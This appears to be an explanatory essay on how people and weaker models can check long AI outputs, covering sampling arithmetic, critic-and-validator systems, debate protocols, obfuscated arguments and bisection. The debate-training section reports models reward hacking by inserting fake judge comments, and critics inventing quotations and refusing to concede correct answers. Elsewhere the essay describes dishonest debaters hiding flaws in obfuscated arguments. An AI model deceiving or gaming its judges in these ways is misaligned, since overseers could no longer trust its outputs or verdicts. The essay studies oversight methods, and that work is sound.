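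The format relies on error-correcting codes, which spread information over a long string. For example, the numbers 3 and 5, at positions 0 and 1, lie on a straight line that continues 7, 9, 11. Instead of giving just the two numbers, the author writes out the first 100 points of the line. If the 5 becomes a 6, the line runs 3, 6, 9, 12 and matches the old one only at position 0, so 99 of the 100 points change. To encode 200 numbers, the author needs a polynomial of degree at most 199. Two different polynomials of this kind agree on at most 199 points, so if the author writes out 20,000 points, changing any of the original numbers changes more than 99% of them. A complete encoding also lets the judge test, by reading a few places, whether the string is close to such a polynomial and whether the numbers it encodes obey the rules of the proof.

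Whoever writes the proof has to do the extra work that makes it easy to check. Quanta Magazine reports that in the 1990s, an encoding of any practical computation would have taken thousands of years to produce and filled a hard drive the size of a planet. Later versions are efficient enough for cryptocurrency software to use in validating large batches of transactions.

For the financial report, someone would first have to express the claim and the accounting rules formally. Even then, a check would find only violations of those rules. If the formal version lists the buyer in unit 137 as an outside customer, the proof will be consistent and pass every test, whether or not that is true.

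### Why sampling units does not work for a single flaw

In a spot check, a judge reads a few units of an ordinary output. These random tests differ from spot checks in q, the highest probability that a false claim passes one check. If q is an upper limit for each check regardless of the results of earlier checks, a false claim passes all r checks with probability at most q^r.

If each check has a 50% chance of missing the flaw (q = 0.5), seven independent checks bring false acceptance down to 0.8%, however long the output is. But if one unit in 200 is flawed and the analyst checks units at random, q is 199/200, even if she recognises every flaw she reads. She needs about 919 draws to bring false acceptance down to 1%, because she can draw the same unit more than once. If she never repeats a unit, she needs to check 198 of the 200.

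| False claim | Chance of passing the first check | Checks needed, with repeats | Checks needed, without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong matrix product, Freivalds' test | at most 50% | 7 | – |
| 200-unit report, 20 flawed units | 90% | 44 | 40 |
| 200-unit report, 1 flawed unit | 99.5% | 919 | 198 |
| 400-unit report, 1 flawed unit | 99.75% | 1,840 | 396 |

At three minutes per unit, 919 checks take 46 hours, while reading the report once takes ten. Sampling works well for finding out whether flaws are common, but the analyst has to read nearly everything to rule out a single flaw. The same limit applies to *Seal, Then Sample*, which divides a model's computation into chunks and proves a random selection of them. It covers the whole computation only if the auditor selects every chunk.

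### When the judge may stop

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc turn this arithmetic into a rule for a human judge who can make mistakes. She first chooses δ, the largest acceptable probability of accepting a false claim. For each check she needs two numbers: q, which assumes that she carries out the check correctly, and c, a lower limit on the probability that she does. Allowing for her mistakes, a false claim passes a check with probability at most

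q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

She starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each passed check. She accepts when the value reaches 1/δ, and rejects at the first failure or when she runs out of time. With q = 0.5, δ = 1% and no mistakes, the value doubles with each pass and reaches 128 after seven, above the required 100.

The rule works because the evidence for a false claim does not grow on average. It is multiplied by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄, and otherwise falls to zero. Since it also starts at 1 and never becomes negative, it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. The judge may therefore stop as soon as the evidence reaches 100, and the 1% limit holds whatever strategy the model uses in its answers.

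The 1% is the chance that the judge accepts a false claim. The share of accepted claims that are false can be higher. In the earlier example of 200-unit reports, only 37% of outputs are sound. If the judge accepts all the sound ones, up to 1.7% of the outputs she accepts will be flawed.

False alarms add up here too. If the judge carries out 99% of checks correctly and the model always supplies what she needs, she is guaranteed to accept a sound claim at least 93% of the time when she makes seven checks. If she checked randomly drawn units from the 200-unit report instead, she would need about 930 checks, and the guaranteed acceptance rate would fall below 0.01%.

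Zhang, Foster and Sedoc work through a similar case, a conference schedule with ten sessions and 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two places at once. They set δ at 5% and assume that the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly. If she draws every requirement at random, she needs 332 passed checks. If she draws only one in five at random and otherwise follows up whatever looks suspicious, she needs 1,663, because under the rule a check based on suspicion doesn't count unless it has a known chance of exposing a conflict. If she made no errors, checking each of the 100 requirements once would show whether the schedule meets them all. When the rule requires more checks than there are units, a full read is better.

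The rule can favour several small checks over one large one. In Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's example with 20 × 20 matrices, five Freivalds tests keep the false acceptance rate below 3.3%, while multiplying the matrices directly allows up to 6.2% because the person may make a mistake during the longer task. These figures depend on assumed rates of human error. When the researchers halve the assumed mental load of direct multiplication, it also meets their targets.

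They have not tested the rule on people, but they ran simulations in which one language model questioned another without prescribed checks. On hard questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, the model Haiku 4.5 accepted 32% of Sonnet 4.6's wrong initial answers unchanged, but only 25% of the right ones. A stronger pair of models did better, with 37% of wrong answers and 74% of right ones accepted unchanged. Acceptance after questioning is good evidence that an answer is right only if the questions would have exposed a wrong one.

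### Is checking easier than producing in general?

Sudoku solutions and factorisations are easier to check than to produce, but John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people are wrong to infer from such cases that checking is easier in general. They often appeal to the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which says that some problems have solutions a computer can check quickly but not find quickly. However, NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture supports only the weaker claim that checking is easier than producing where checking is already easy.

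His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops. It is easy to write one, such as a program that prints a word and ends, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it halts.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replies that a judge may demand an output that is easy to check. A judge who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches high and gets one barely over that height can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, if the judge asks for a program that halts and gets one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, the judge can tell the author to try again.

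The author can often meet the demand with little effort because they know things the judge does not. Someone who multiplies two large primes can easily supply the primes along with the product. With only the product, the judge would face a hard factoring problem to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

Wentworth objects that an author may be looking for outputs that fool the judge, in which case the judge has to be right about whatever the author sends. He adds that reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error.

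A long report is easier to check than an arbitrary program. It has a finite number of units, so a judge who can recognise the flaws will finish checking it. Wentworth's point about having to be right everywhere still applies.

Christiano's demand helps with the report in two ways. If the analyst insists that every figure come with its ledger entry and the buyer's name, checking each one might take one minute instead of three. The full read then takes three hours and 20 minutes, though that time still doubles if the report doubles in length. If she insists on a form she can test as a whole, such as a list of internal sales to compare with the buyers' accounts, she doesn't have to search for that kind of flaw.

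But a judge sends an output back only when she notices that she can't check it. Unit 137 is clear and looks right, so she would never ask for another version. Christiano attributes almost all of the difficulty to this need to search everywhere. Since a witness is usually easy to check, he would have AI systems do the searching.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some evidence that models find checking easier than solving. Three models attempted difficult open-ended mathematics problems and then judged the steps of their own solutions. The share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right when solving. However, a model could make the two shares equal just by approving every step, since it would then agree with the human graders on exactly the steps that were right. The result shows some skill at spotting errors, but it doesn't show that a model could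 find every error in a long solution.

### Conditions that make checking easy

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, lists five properties that make a task easy to verify, and argues that they also make it easy to train AI on:

- people agree on what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution;
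- the check can rank solutions as better or worse.

Someone judging a single report has little need to check many solutions at once or rank them. They do need a check that closely tracks quality, which is hard to achieve when one flaw is decisive, because a check can track quality on average and still miss that flaw. Wei says that a layperson can quickly verify whether a site like Instagram works properly. That is true of what they can see on the screen, but a quick look won't uncover a security hole.

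Wei also gives cases where checking saves no work. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them, and fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. He recommends preparing the check in advance, for example with an answer key or a set of test cases. A firm that receives a revenue report every quarter could prepare its list of internal sales once and then update it.

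### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A test compares an output with a stated expectation. Suppose the AI system writes a program to compute the group's revenue, and the firm tries it on 50 old ledgers with known totals. If none of the ledgers contains an internal sale, and nobody has written down the rule about internal sales, the program can pass all 50 tests and still count the €14 million twice. Drawing tests at random from those ledgers doesn't help. In the conference example, the known chance of exposing a conflict depends on a complete list of requirements.

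Even when a formal requirement exists, passing tests may not show that an output meets it. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) examines model-written specifications, which are precise statements of what a program should do. Only 31.0% of the specifications that passed all its test-based criteria could be proved equivalent to the intended one. Some of the others may still be correct, because the prover fails more often as proofs get harder, but passing the tests did not establish which.

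Writing down the requirement can be a large task. Wentworth's example is a customer who receives a big piece of code from a contractor. Stating what she wants in a formal language may take as much work as writing the code. A model could draft the requirements, but *Judging Is Not Enumerating* reviews research which found that models write much worse grading criteria than people do, and that the weakness is in writing the criteria, not applying them. The evidence is mixed, however. Another study it cites found that models were better at producing the expected results for software tests than at recognising which expected results are correct.

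A judge who relies on a list of requirements should finalise it before she questions the model. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc have their organiser do this so that the model's answers cannot change what she checks.

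## Letting a critic search and checking only what it finds

Christiano suggests having AI systems do the searching, which divides the judge's task in two. A critic goes through the whole output and proposes errors. The judge checks each proposed error and rejects the output if at least one is both real and decisive. The critic still has to search all 200 units of the financial report, but the analyst only has to check a short list.

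Early tests of this idea gave people critiques written by language models. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that these critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, and *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) found the same for model-written code. The critics sometimes reported problems that did not exist. Saunders et al. also found that larger models were better critics but wrote outputs that were harder to criticise, so larger models do not automatically make judging easier.

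### How the critic and the judge share the work

Suppose the critic objects to 90% of flawed units and 5% of sound ones. It will then raise about ten false objections to a sound 200-unit report. If the analyst needs six minutes to check each, she spends one hour on the report instead of ten hours.

More generally, let t be her time to read a unit, v her time to check an objection, and b the share of sound units to which the critic objects. For a sound report, she spends bv/t of the time a full read would take, which here is 0.05 × 6/3 = 10%. Her work still doubles when the report doubles in length, because the critic raises more false objections. If the critic objected to half of all sound units, she would save no time.

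The limit on false alarms stays the same, but it now applies to the critic and the analyst combined. To reject at most 5% of sound 200-unit reports, they can together wrongly flag only about one sound unit in 3,900. If the critic objects to one sound unit in 20, the analyst can wrongly confirm only about one in 195 of those objections. That is still demanding, but each objection comes with a stated reason, and she can spend more time on it than she could on each unit if she checked them all.

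The analyst's misses also add to the critic's. If the critic proposes 90% of decisive flaws and the analyst confirms 95% of those, together they catch about 86%.

### Proposing errors at several scales

Nie and colleagues built a system called OSVerify that divides the work this way. A model splits the complete solution to a mathematics problem into two consecutive parts at a suitable boundary, and can then split each part again. This gives up to seven pieces: the whole solution, two parts and four smaller parts. The model stops earlier if a part is too small to split usefully.

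For each piece, the critic receives the problem, the complete solution and the piece to concentrate on, and lists possible errors. It reports omissions, such as a missing case or an unproved bound, only when it looks at the whole solution, because material missing from one part may be elsewhere in the solution.

The critic is instructed to supply something close to a witness. It must quote the passage, explain why the claim fails, and show how the failure undermines the conclusion. It must also ignore gaps that a competent reader could fill by standard methods.

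A validator then checks each proposed error separately, again with the full problem and solution. It decides whether the error is real and, if so, whether it invalidates the solution ("substantial") or not ("minor"). It does this 16 times for each error, and the error's score is the share of answers that are "substantial". OSVerify rejects a solution if its highest-scoring error reaches a chosen threshold.

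The AUROC figures given earlier, 0.68 for judging whole solutions and 0.90 for judging proposed errors, are part of the case for separating the two tasks. The 0.90 figure calls for some caution because another model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which proposed errors counted as substantial.

Comparing complete systems gives more direct evidence. The baseline is voting, in which the same model judges the whole solution 16 times and the system rejects it if enough verdicts are negative. The table shows the share of flawed solutions each method rejected while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of sound ones. All three methods used gpt-oss-120b, and in the last column the validator had extra training.

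| Benchmark | Sound / flawed solutions | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 50 / 58 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 37 / 163 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35 / 59 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

More voting did not close the gap. When Nie and colleagues raised the number of verdicts from 16 to 64, the share of flawed solutions that voting rejected fell from 41.4% to 39.7% on Putnam100 and stayed at 35.6% on FirstProof-Eval. Extra votes give a more precise estimate of how often the model rejects a solution, but they don't direct it to a passage it has overlooked.

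When both methods used about 128,000 tokens per solution on Putnam100, OSVerify rejected 86.2% of flawed solutions and voting rejected 41.4%, so OSVerify's advantage does not come simply from using more computation. On Hard2Verify, the critic proposed 672 possible errors in 200 solutions, and validating them took about half of all the tokens.

Training the validator helped most where the limit on false rejections was strictest. On Putnam100, the untrained version could not reject any flawed solutions without also rejecting a sound one, so at least one sound solution must have drawn a false objection that scored as high as any real error. After training, OSVerify rejected 85.8% of flawed solutions with no false rejections. Training brought no improvement on Hard2Verify, because the validator was already confirming nearly all the real errors the critic found, and catching more would have required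 a better search.

These percentages come from small samples. A 5% limit on 35 sound research proofs allows only one false rejection, and Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same solutions they used for the comparison. In a fairer test, they set the thresholds on 100 other sound Putnam solutions. With a 5% target, OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 flawed solutions and 2 of 50 sound ones, while voting could not reject anything. They did not repeat this test on research-level proofs.

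With stronger models, OSVerify also found non-trivial mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions held after revision, so the mistakes matter to someone who relies on the proofs as written but not to someone who only needs to know whether the main theorems are true.

### How many expert reviews a filter saves

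If experts review every solution that passes a filter, the filter's value depends on how many reviews they need for each sound solution they find. Let p be the base rate of sound solutions, T the share of flawed solutions the filter rejects, and F the share of sound solutions it wrongly rejects. Nie and colleagues give the average number of reviews per sound solution as

1 + (1 − p)(1 − T) / (p(1 − F)).

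The 1 counts the review of the sound solution itself, and the rest is the number of flawed solutions that pass for each sound one. If 50 of 1,000 candidates are sound and a filter wrongly rejects 5% of those, 47.5 sound solutions pass on average. If the filter also rejects 36% of the 950 flawed candidates, as voting did on FirstProof-Eval, 608 of them pass, and experts need about 13.8 reviews per sound solution. If it rejects 58%, as OSVerify did, 399 pass, and experts need about 9.4 reviews. Without a filter, they would need 20.

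The saving is largest when sound solutions are rare. If half the candidates were sound, the same improvement would reduce the number of reviews only from 1.67 to 1.44.

The formula treats all reviews as equally long, but an expert can stop reading once she confirms a decisive flaw. If that happens halfway through on average, the workload in the first example falls from 7.4 full reads per sound solution to 5.2. The proportional saving is nearly the same, about 30%. However, the flaws that get past a filter may also be the ones experts find hardest to spot.

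### Whether a weaker judge uses the critique

In OSVerify, the model that proposes errors usually also validates them. Elasky and colleagues instead used a weaker model as the judge. A stronger model answered a programming or logic problem, and another copy of that model read the answer, agreed or disagreed, and argued for its view. The weaker model then decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers called this debate and compared it with consultancy, in which the model that wrote the answer defends it and there is no critic.

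They measured the judge's performance by macro-F1. For correct answers, F1 combines the share the judge recognises with how often it is right when it calls an answer correct. Macro-F1 averages this with the same score for incorrect answers, so a judge that approves everything scores low. The last two columns of the table come from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. They show how often it worked through the problem itself instead of relying on what the others had said.

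| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
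| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate improved the judgements of the first three pairs and made no significant difference to the other two. In those three pairs, the judge accepted wrong answers less often and rejected right answers about as often. With a simpler judge prompt, the first pair's gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, mainly because the judge did better under consultancy.

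In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a case where a critic helped the judge catch a flaw. The task was to build a tree, a branching network with one root, from n nodes so that the sizes of all its subtrees added up to a given number s. The proposed program treated the task as impossible only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave a failing case. The judge then worked out the minimum itself and traced the input n = 3, s = 3, which the program allows even though the sum must be at least 5. It rejected the program.

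In another case, a correct critique failed to help. The program was right for n ≥ 1 but wrong for n = 0, and the critique identified this error. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks that listed n = 0 as a special case handled by the code, and it dismissed the objection with high confidence. The code had no such special case and printed 4 for n = 0. The judge had been given the failing input but did not run the code on it, even by hand.

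Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic classifies answers better than the judge does alone and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairs, so the five pairs can't show how much each condition matters. The n = 0 case does show that whether the judge checks the claims can decide the outcome even when the critic is right. When debate worked, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's, so the critic's ability seems to limit how much the judge can gain.

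Removing the exchanges between author and critic after the first critique made no measurable difference in the successful pairs, and 94–99% of the verdicts stayed the same. Someone who only needs a verdict could therefore use the shorter sequence of answer, critique and judgement. Elasky and colleagues recommend that anyone relying on it for a new kind of task first test on labelled examples whether the critic beats the judge, and read transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

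### Training the author and the critic against each other

An author that trains on a judge's verdicts may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic could prevent this. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that did not change during training. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the model under training also played the critic. The author's reward was the share of eight judge verdicts that accepted its answer, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

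Without a critic, the author's reward rose while its accuracy fell, as it learned to win approval for wrong answers. It inserted comments that seemed to come from the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The author's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but it also kept accuracy near that peak as training continued. The second effect is more useful, because without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training.

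The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 50 to 150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle error. Even then, the critic learned to quibble over ambiguous wording. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward was higher when the judge rejected them, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct.

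When the judge was weakened further, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the author had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the author reply helped here, although replies made no difference in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. Replies may matter more when many objections are false.

In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic using rewards based on correct labels. It learned to classify solutions accurately when they rewarded accuracy, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict.

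The results of such training are still mixed. Kenton and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the author also became more accurate but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of the problems before training, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by limiting the length of its reasoning.

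Both research teams also had trouble with mathematics. If only the final answer counts, finding a wrong step does not prove the answer wrong. The judge may have to work out the answer herself, which removes much of the advantage of having a witness. In pilot debates, Elasky and colleagues found that solutions with nonsensical steps often reached the correct answer. They propose grading against a list of specific requirements, so that a critic can challenge each one separately.

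### When the critic finds nothing

An output may be flawed even if its critic finds no error. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, 37% of 200-unit reports are sound, and that the critic and judge together catch 80% of flawed reports and never reject a sound one. Then 75% of the reports that pass are sound. If they catch 95% of flawed reports, the figure rises to 92%. In the OSVerify example, where 5% of solutions are sound before filtering, about 11% of those that pass are sound, even though the filter removes more than half of the flawed ones.

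The judge therefore needs an estimate of how often the critic finds flaws in outputs of this kind. A critic that misses many flaws can still look careful if every objection it makes is sound. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critics erred mostly by endorsing wrong answers rather than by inventing objections. A critic that is the same model as the author may also overlook the same flaws, as Song's comparison of reviewers suggests.

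### Flaws with no single location

A critic works best when it can point to one bad unit, but some outputs fail because of many small errors. Suppose 40 estimates in the financial report are each €350,000 too high, which is within the firm's tolerance for a single estimate. Together they raise the total by €14 million. A validator that checks one estimate at a time would rate each error as minor. OSVerify uses the highest score of any single error, so it would not reject the report even with 40 of them.

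The critic could combine them into one objection, that the estimates are consistently too high. Checking this takes more work than looking up one buyer, but the analyst doesn't have to check all 40 estimates. If errors were equally likely to go in either direction, ten randomly chosen estimates would all be too high only about once in 1,000 cases. A sample can reveal a widespread bias, but she would still have to check all 40 to calculate its effect on the total.

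Elasky and colleagues expect a similar difficulty with AI agents that take long sequences of actions. Each step may look acceptable even if the sequence as a whole hides an attempt to cheat. A critic then has to show how several steps fit together.

### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

A longer debate could reduce the judge's work further by letting the critic narrow down a dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. A critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for one input. The function's author traces the calculation, and the critic challenges a step that calls a library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the production system uses a different version. The judge then only has to look up the version number.

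If each exchange halves the disputed part, eight exchanges are enough to reach one unit out of 200. But the critic has to pick the half that contains the flaw each time. If it picks at random, it will reach a lone flaw in only about one in 200 debates.

Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest author could exploit this in *Debate update* (2020). In their test debates on physics questions, with human judges and debaters, the dishonest side could build a long argument for a wrong answer, containing an error that both sides knew was there but neither could locate. Barnes and Christiano called such arguments obfuscated.

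Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors nobody has published. A test shows that it is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest author chooses a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but a critic who could always identify a false one could factor the number. If the debate moves to one of the claims, the author can split that claim again in the same way.

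The judge cannot reject every argument whose critic says, "There is an error somewhere, but I don't know where," because a dishonest critic can say the same about a long, correct argument. In both cases, almost every step the judge checks will be sound. Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might spot the trick in the factoring example, because the honest and dishonest arguments look so different. They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart.

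They also give a general method for constructing such arguments. The author picks a related claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that this claim is true and supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After enough rounds, it is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

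Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search through it would probably expose an error. The argument must therefore be short enough, or fail only when many steps are wrong. If there is enough computing time to check every step, the author can write out the full argument and a model can read it for flaws, without an elaborate debate.

The financial report is short enough for a critic to examine all 200 units and discover the internal sale in unit 137 by looking up the buyer. Obfuscation becomes a problem when the full argument is too long for the critic to search, or when the critic can't determine whether the individual claims are true.

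Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol that no longer requires the critic to locate the flaw. The author, called the prover, divides its claim into q smaller claims. The critic, now called the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then chooses a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The two repeat this with smaller claims until a person can judge one directly. The prover is rewarded for exposing errors in the estimates, with larger rewards in proportion to the size of the errors.

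Suppose an argument has ten claims, exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks will probably be true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error falls to one point. The prover gains little, and the estimator can win without finding the false claim.

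This protection also lets a cautious estimator defeat a correct argument by casting slight doubt on many of its claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for honest provers only if their arguments are stable. This means that if each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. In their example, the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. For this argument, ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

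An output that a single flaw can invalidate is much less stable. If it consists of q claims that must all be true, and at most one of them is wrong at a time, the chance that the conclusion fails can reach qε, so ρ equals q, the largest value possible for an argument with q claims. The guarantee still holds in principle, but the honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks to 1/512 if the prover splits a conjunction of 256 units in half eight times. The estimator has to be precise enough to match, and the proven bound on its work grows at least with the square of the number of units. Checking every unit would take less work. The protocol should therefore save work mainly on arguments that can survive some errors.

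Three additional authors found a mistake in the definition of stability in the 2025 version of the main theorem and corrected it in the July 2026 version. The result is theoretical, and its guarantee depends on honest provers finding stable arguments. Barnes praised the technical work, but said it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that divide claims into smaller ones.

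## Choosing between two outputs by settling where they differ

A rival output can do part of a critic's work, because its conflicts with the first output show the judge where to look.

### From two totals to one unit

To choose between two outputs, the judge can proceed as follows:

1. Match the units that answer the same sub-question, whatever their order or wording.
2. List the disagreement set, including anything that only one output covers.
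3. Drop the differences that cannot affect the result.
4. For each remaining difference, find the cheapest check whose outcome depends on which output is right.
5. Carry out the checks, and make sure that the settled differences explain the whole gap between the two results.

Suppose both financial reports divide their 200 units into five regions, each with five subsidiaries of eight units, and print a subtotal for each region and subsidiary. The totals are €412 million and €398 million. The analyst compares the five regional subtotals and finds one that differs. She then compares the five subsidiaries in that region, and finally the eight units of the one subsidiary whose subtotals differ. She compares 18 pairs in all, which takes nine minutes at half a minute per pair.

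The two reports differ on three of the eight units. In one, the first report rounds a figure to the nearest thousand euros and the second to the nearest euro. In another, the reports put the same freight income under different headings. Neither difference can change the total by €14 million, so she drops both. In the third, unit 137, the first report counts a €14 million sale as revenue and the second leaves it out.

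Both reports accept that the subsidiary in unit 137 invoiced €14 million, so looking up the invoice amount or redoing the addition wouldn't show which report is right. Reconciling all of the subsidiary's accounts would, but it would take hours. She can instead look up who the buyer is, because the first report is right if the buyer is an outside customer and the second is right if it belongs to the group. If reading the three units takes nine minutes and looking up the buyer takes 12, she can settle the dispute within half an hour.

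Subtracting €14 million from the first total gives exactly €398 million, so any other differences between the reports must cancel out. If €3 million of the gap were still unexplained, she would know she had missed something.

Tracing the subtotals also let her skip the misspelt name in unit 52, which is in another region. It would also have skipped two large differences that cancel each other out within one region. That is acceptable if the firm needs only the total, but if it also relies on the figures for single subsidiaries, she has to compare all 200 pairs. This takes 100 minutes, and twice as long if the reports are twice as long.

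Matching units also helps the analyst find omissions. If one report leaves out a subsidiary that the other includes, the units about that subsidiary have no match.

If exactly one report is right (premise 5), she can stop at the first decisive flaw she confirms. Without that premise, the first report may be wrong about unit 137 but right about another disputed unit, so she has to settle every difference that matters.

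The disagreement set usually grows with length too. If each unit of each report has a 0.5% chance of containing a decisive flaw, two 200-unit reports together contain about two such flaws, and two 1,000-unit reports about ten. Harmless differences may be far more common. If 10% of matched units differ in ways that don't matter, the analyst comparing all 200 pairs has to read and discard about 20 harmless differences to find the two that matter, and most of her time goes into step 3.

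### The gain that comes from comparing at all

Comparing the two reports would help somewhat even if the analyst did not know where they differed. The size of the benefit can be calculated from the earlier model, in which suspicion scores have a mean of 0 for sound items and d' for flawed ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Here, an item can be a single unit or a whole output.

Suppose half of the items are flawed and the judge sees one at a time. An unbiased judge puts her threshold halfway between the two means, at d'/2. She is right about a flawed item if chance does not pull its score down by more than d'/2, and right about a sound item if chance does not push its score up by more than d'/2. Both have the same probability, so her accuracy is

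Φ(d'/2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below x.

In a forced choice she sees one flawed item and one sound item and rejects the one that looks more suspicious. The flawed item's score minus the sound item's score has mean d'. If the two impressions are independent, their variances add up to 2, so the difference has a standard deviation of √2. She is right whenever the difference is positive, which gives an accuracy of

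Φ(d'/√2).

| d' | Accuracy on single items | Accuracy in forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% |
| 3 | 93% | 98% |

For a judge of single items, switching to forced choice helps as much as raising d' by 41% would, because d'/√2 is √2 times d'/2. Neither formula includes the item's length, so length matters only by lowering d'.

Suppose a judge has a d' of 2.9 for single units. If an output consists of one unit, she is right 93% of the time when she sees one output and 98% in a forced choice. If each output instead has 200 units, with one flaw in the flawed outputs, and she judges an output by its most suspicious unit, her accuracy is about 68% on single outputs with the best threshold and about 74% in a forced choice. Both figures correspond to a d' of roughly 0.9 for whole outputs. But if she knows that the outputs differ only in unit 137 and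 compares just the two versions of it, her accuracy returns to 98%. Most of the benefit of comparing long outputs therefore comes from knowing where they differ.

The forced-choice formula assumes that the judge's errors on the two items are uncorrelated. Two versions of the same passage may share a feature that makes both look odd, such as an unfamiliar term, and the error this causes cancels when she compares them. If the errors have correlation r, her accuracy is Φ(d'/√(2(1 − r))). At d' = 1, a correlation of 0.5 raises her accuracy from 76% to 84%. Matching units before comparing them can therefore make each comparison more accurate as well as shorten the search.

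Both formulas also assume an unbiased judge. Notes from the University of Birmingham give the accuracy on single items for any threshold as 0.5 + (H − F)/2, where H is the hit rate and F the false alarm rate. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* (Lesmes, Lu and colleagues, 2015) describes three equally sensitive observers whose different thresholds give them false alarm rates of 2.5%, 10% and 40%. At d' = 1, their accuracy would be 57%, 64% and 69%. Judged by accuracy alone, the most cautious observer would seem worse than the others. Landy explains in *Signal Detection Theory* that this is why researchers estimate discriminability and bias separately.

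Forced choice removes the threshold for calling something flawed, but it allows other biases. If a judge at d' = 1 favours the first output, choosing the second only when it looks better by a full unit of her noise, her accuracy falls from 76% to 71%. Lesmes and colleagues cite researchers who doubt that forced choice is as free of bias as psychologists have often assumed. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* criticises the related assumption that people can always make an informed choice between two items. When people may answer "same", the usual model assumes that they can't tell two similar items apart. In a forced choice they would have to guess, and they can do so out of habit.

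### Bisecting a computation

Computer scientists have worked out how a judge can find a decisive difference with very little reading. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) considers a client whose computer is too weak for a calculation. The client gives the calculation to several untrusted servers and gets the correct answer as long as one of them is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be honest.

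If two servers return the same answer, the client accepts it. If the answers differ, a referee, who may be the client, proceeds as follows:

1. Both servers start from the same state, which contains everything the calculation needs, and they disagree about the final state.
2. The referee asks both for the state halfway through.
3. If these states match, the conflict arises in the second half. If they differ, it arises in the first half.
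4. The referee halves the remaining stretch in the same way until a single step is left. The servers agree about the state before this step and disagree about the state after it.
5. The referee carries out that one step and rejects any server whose result is wrong.

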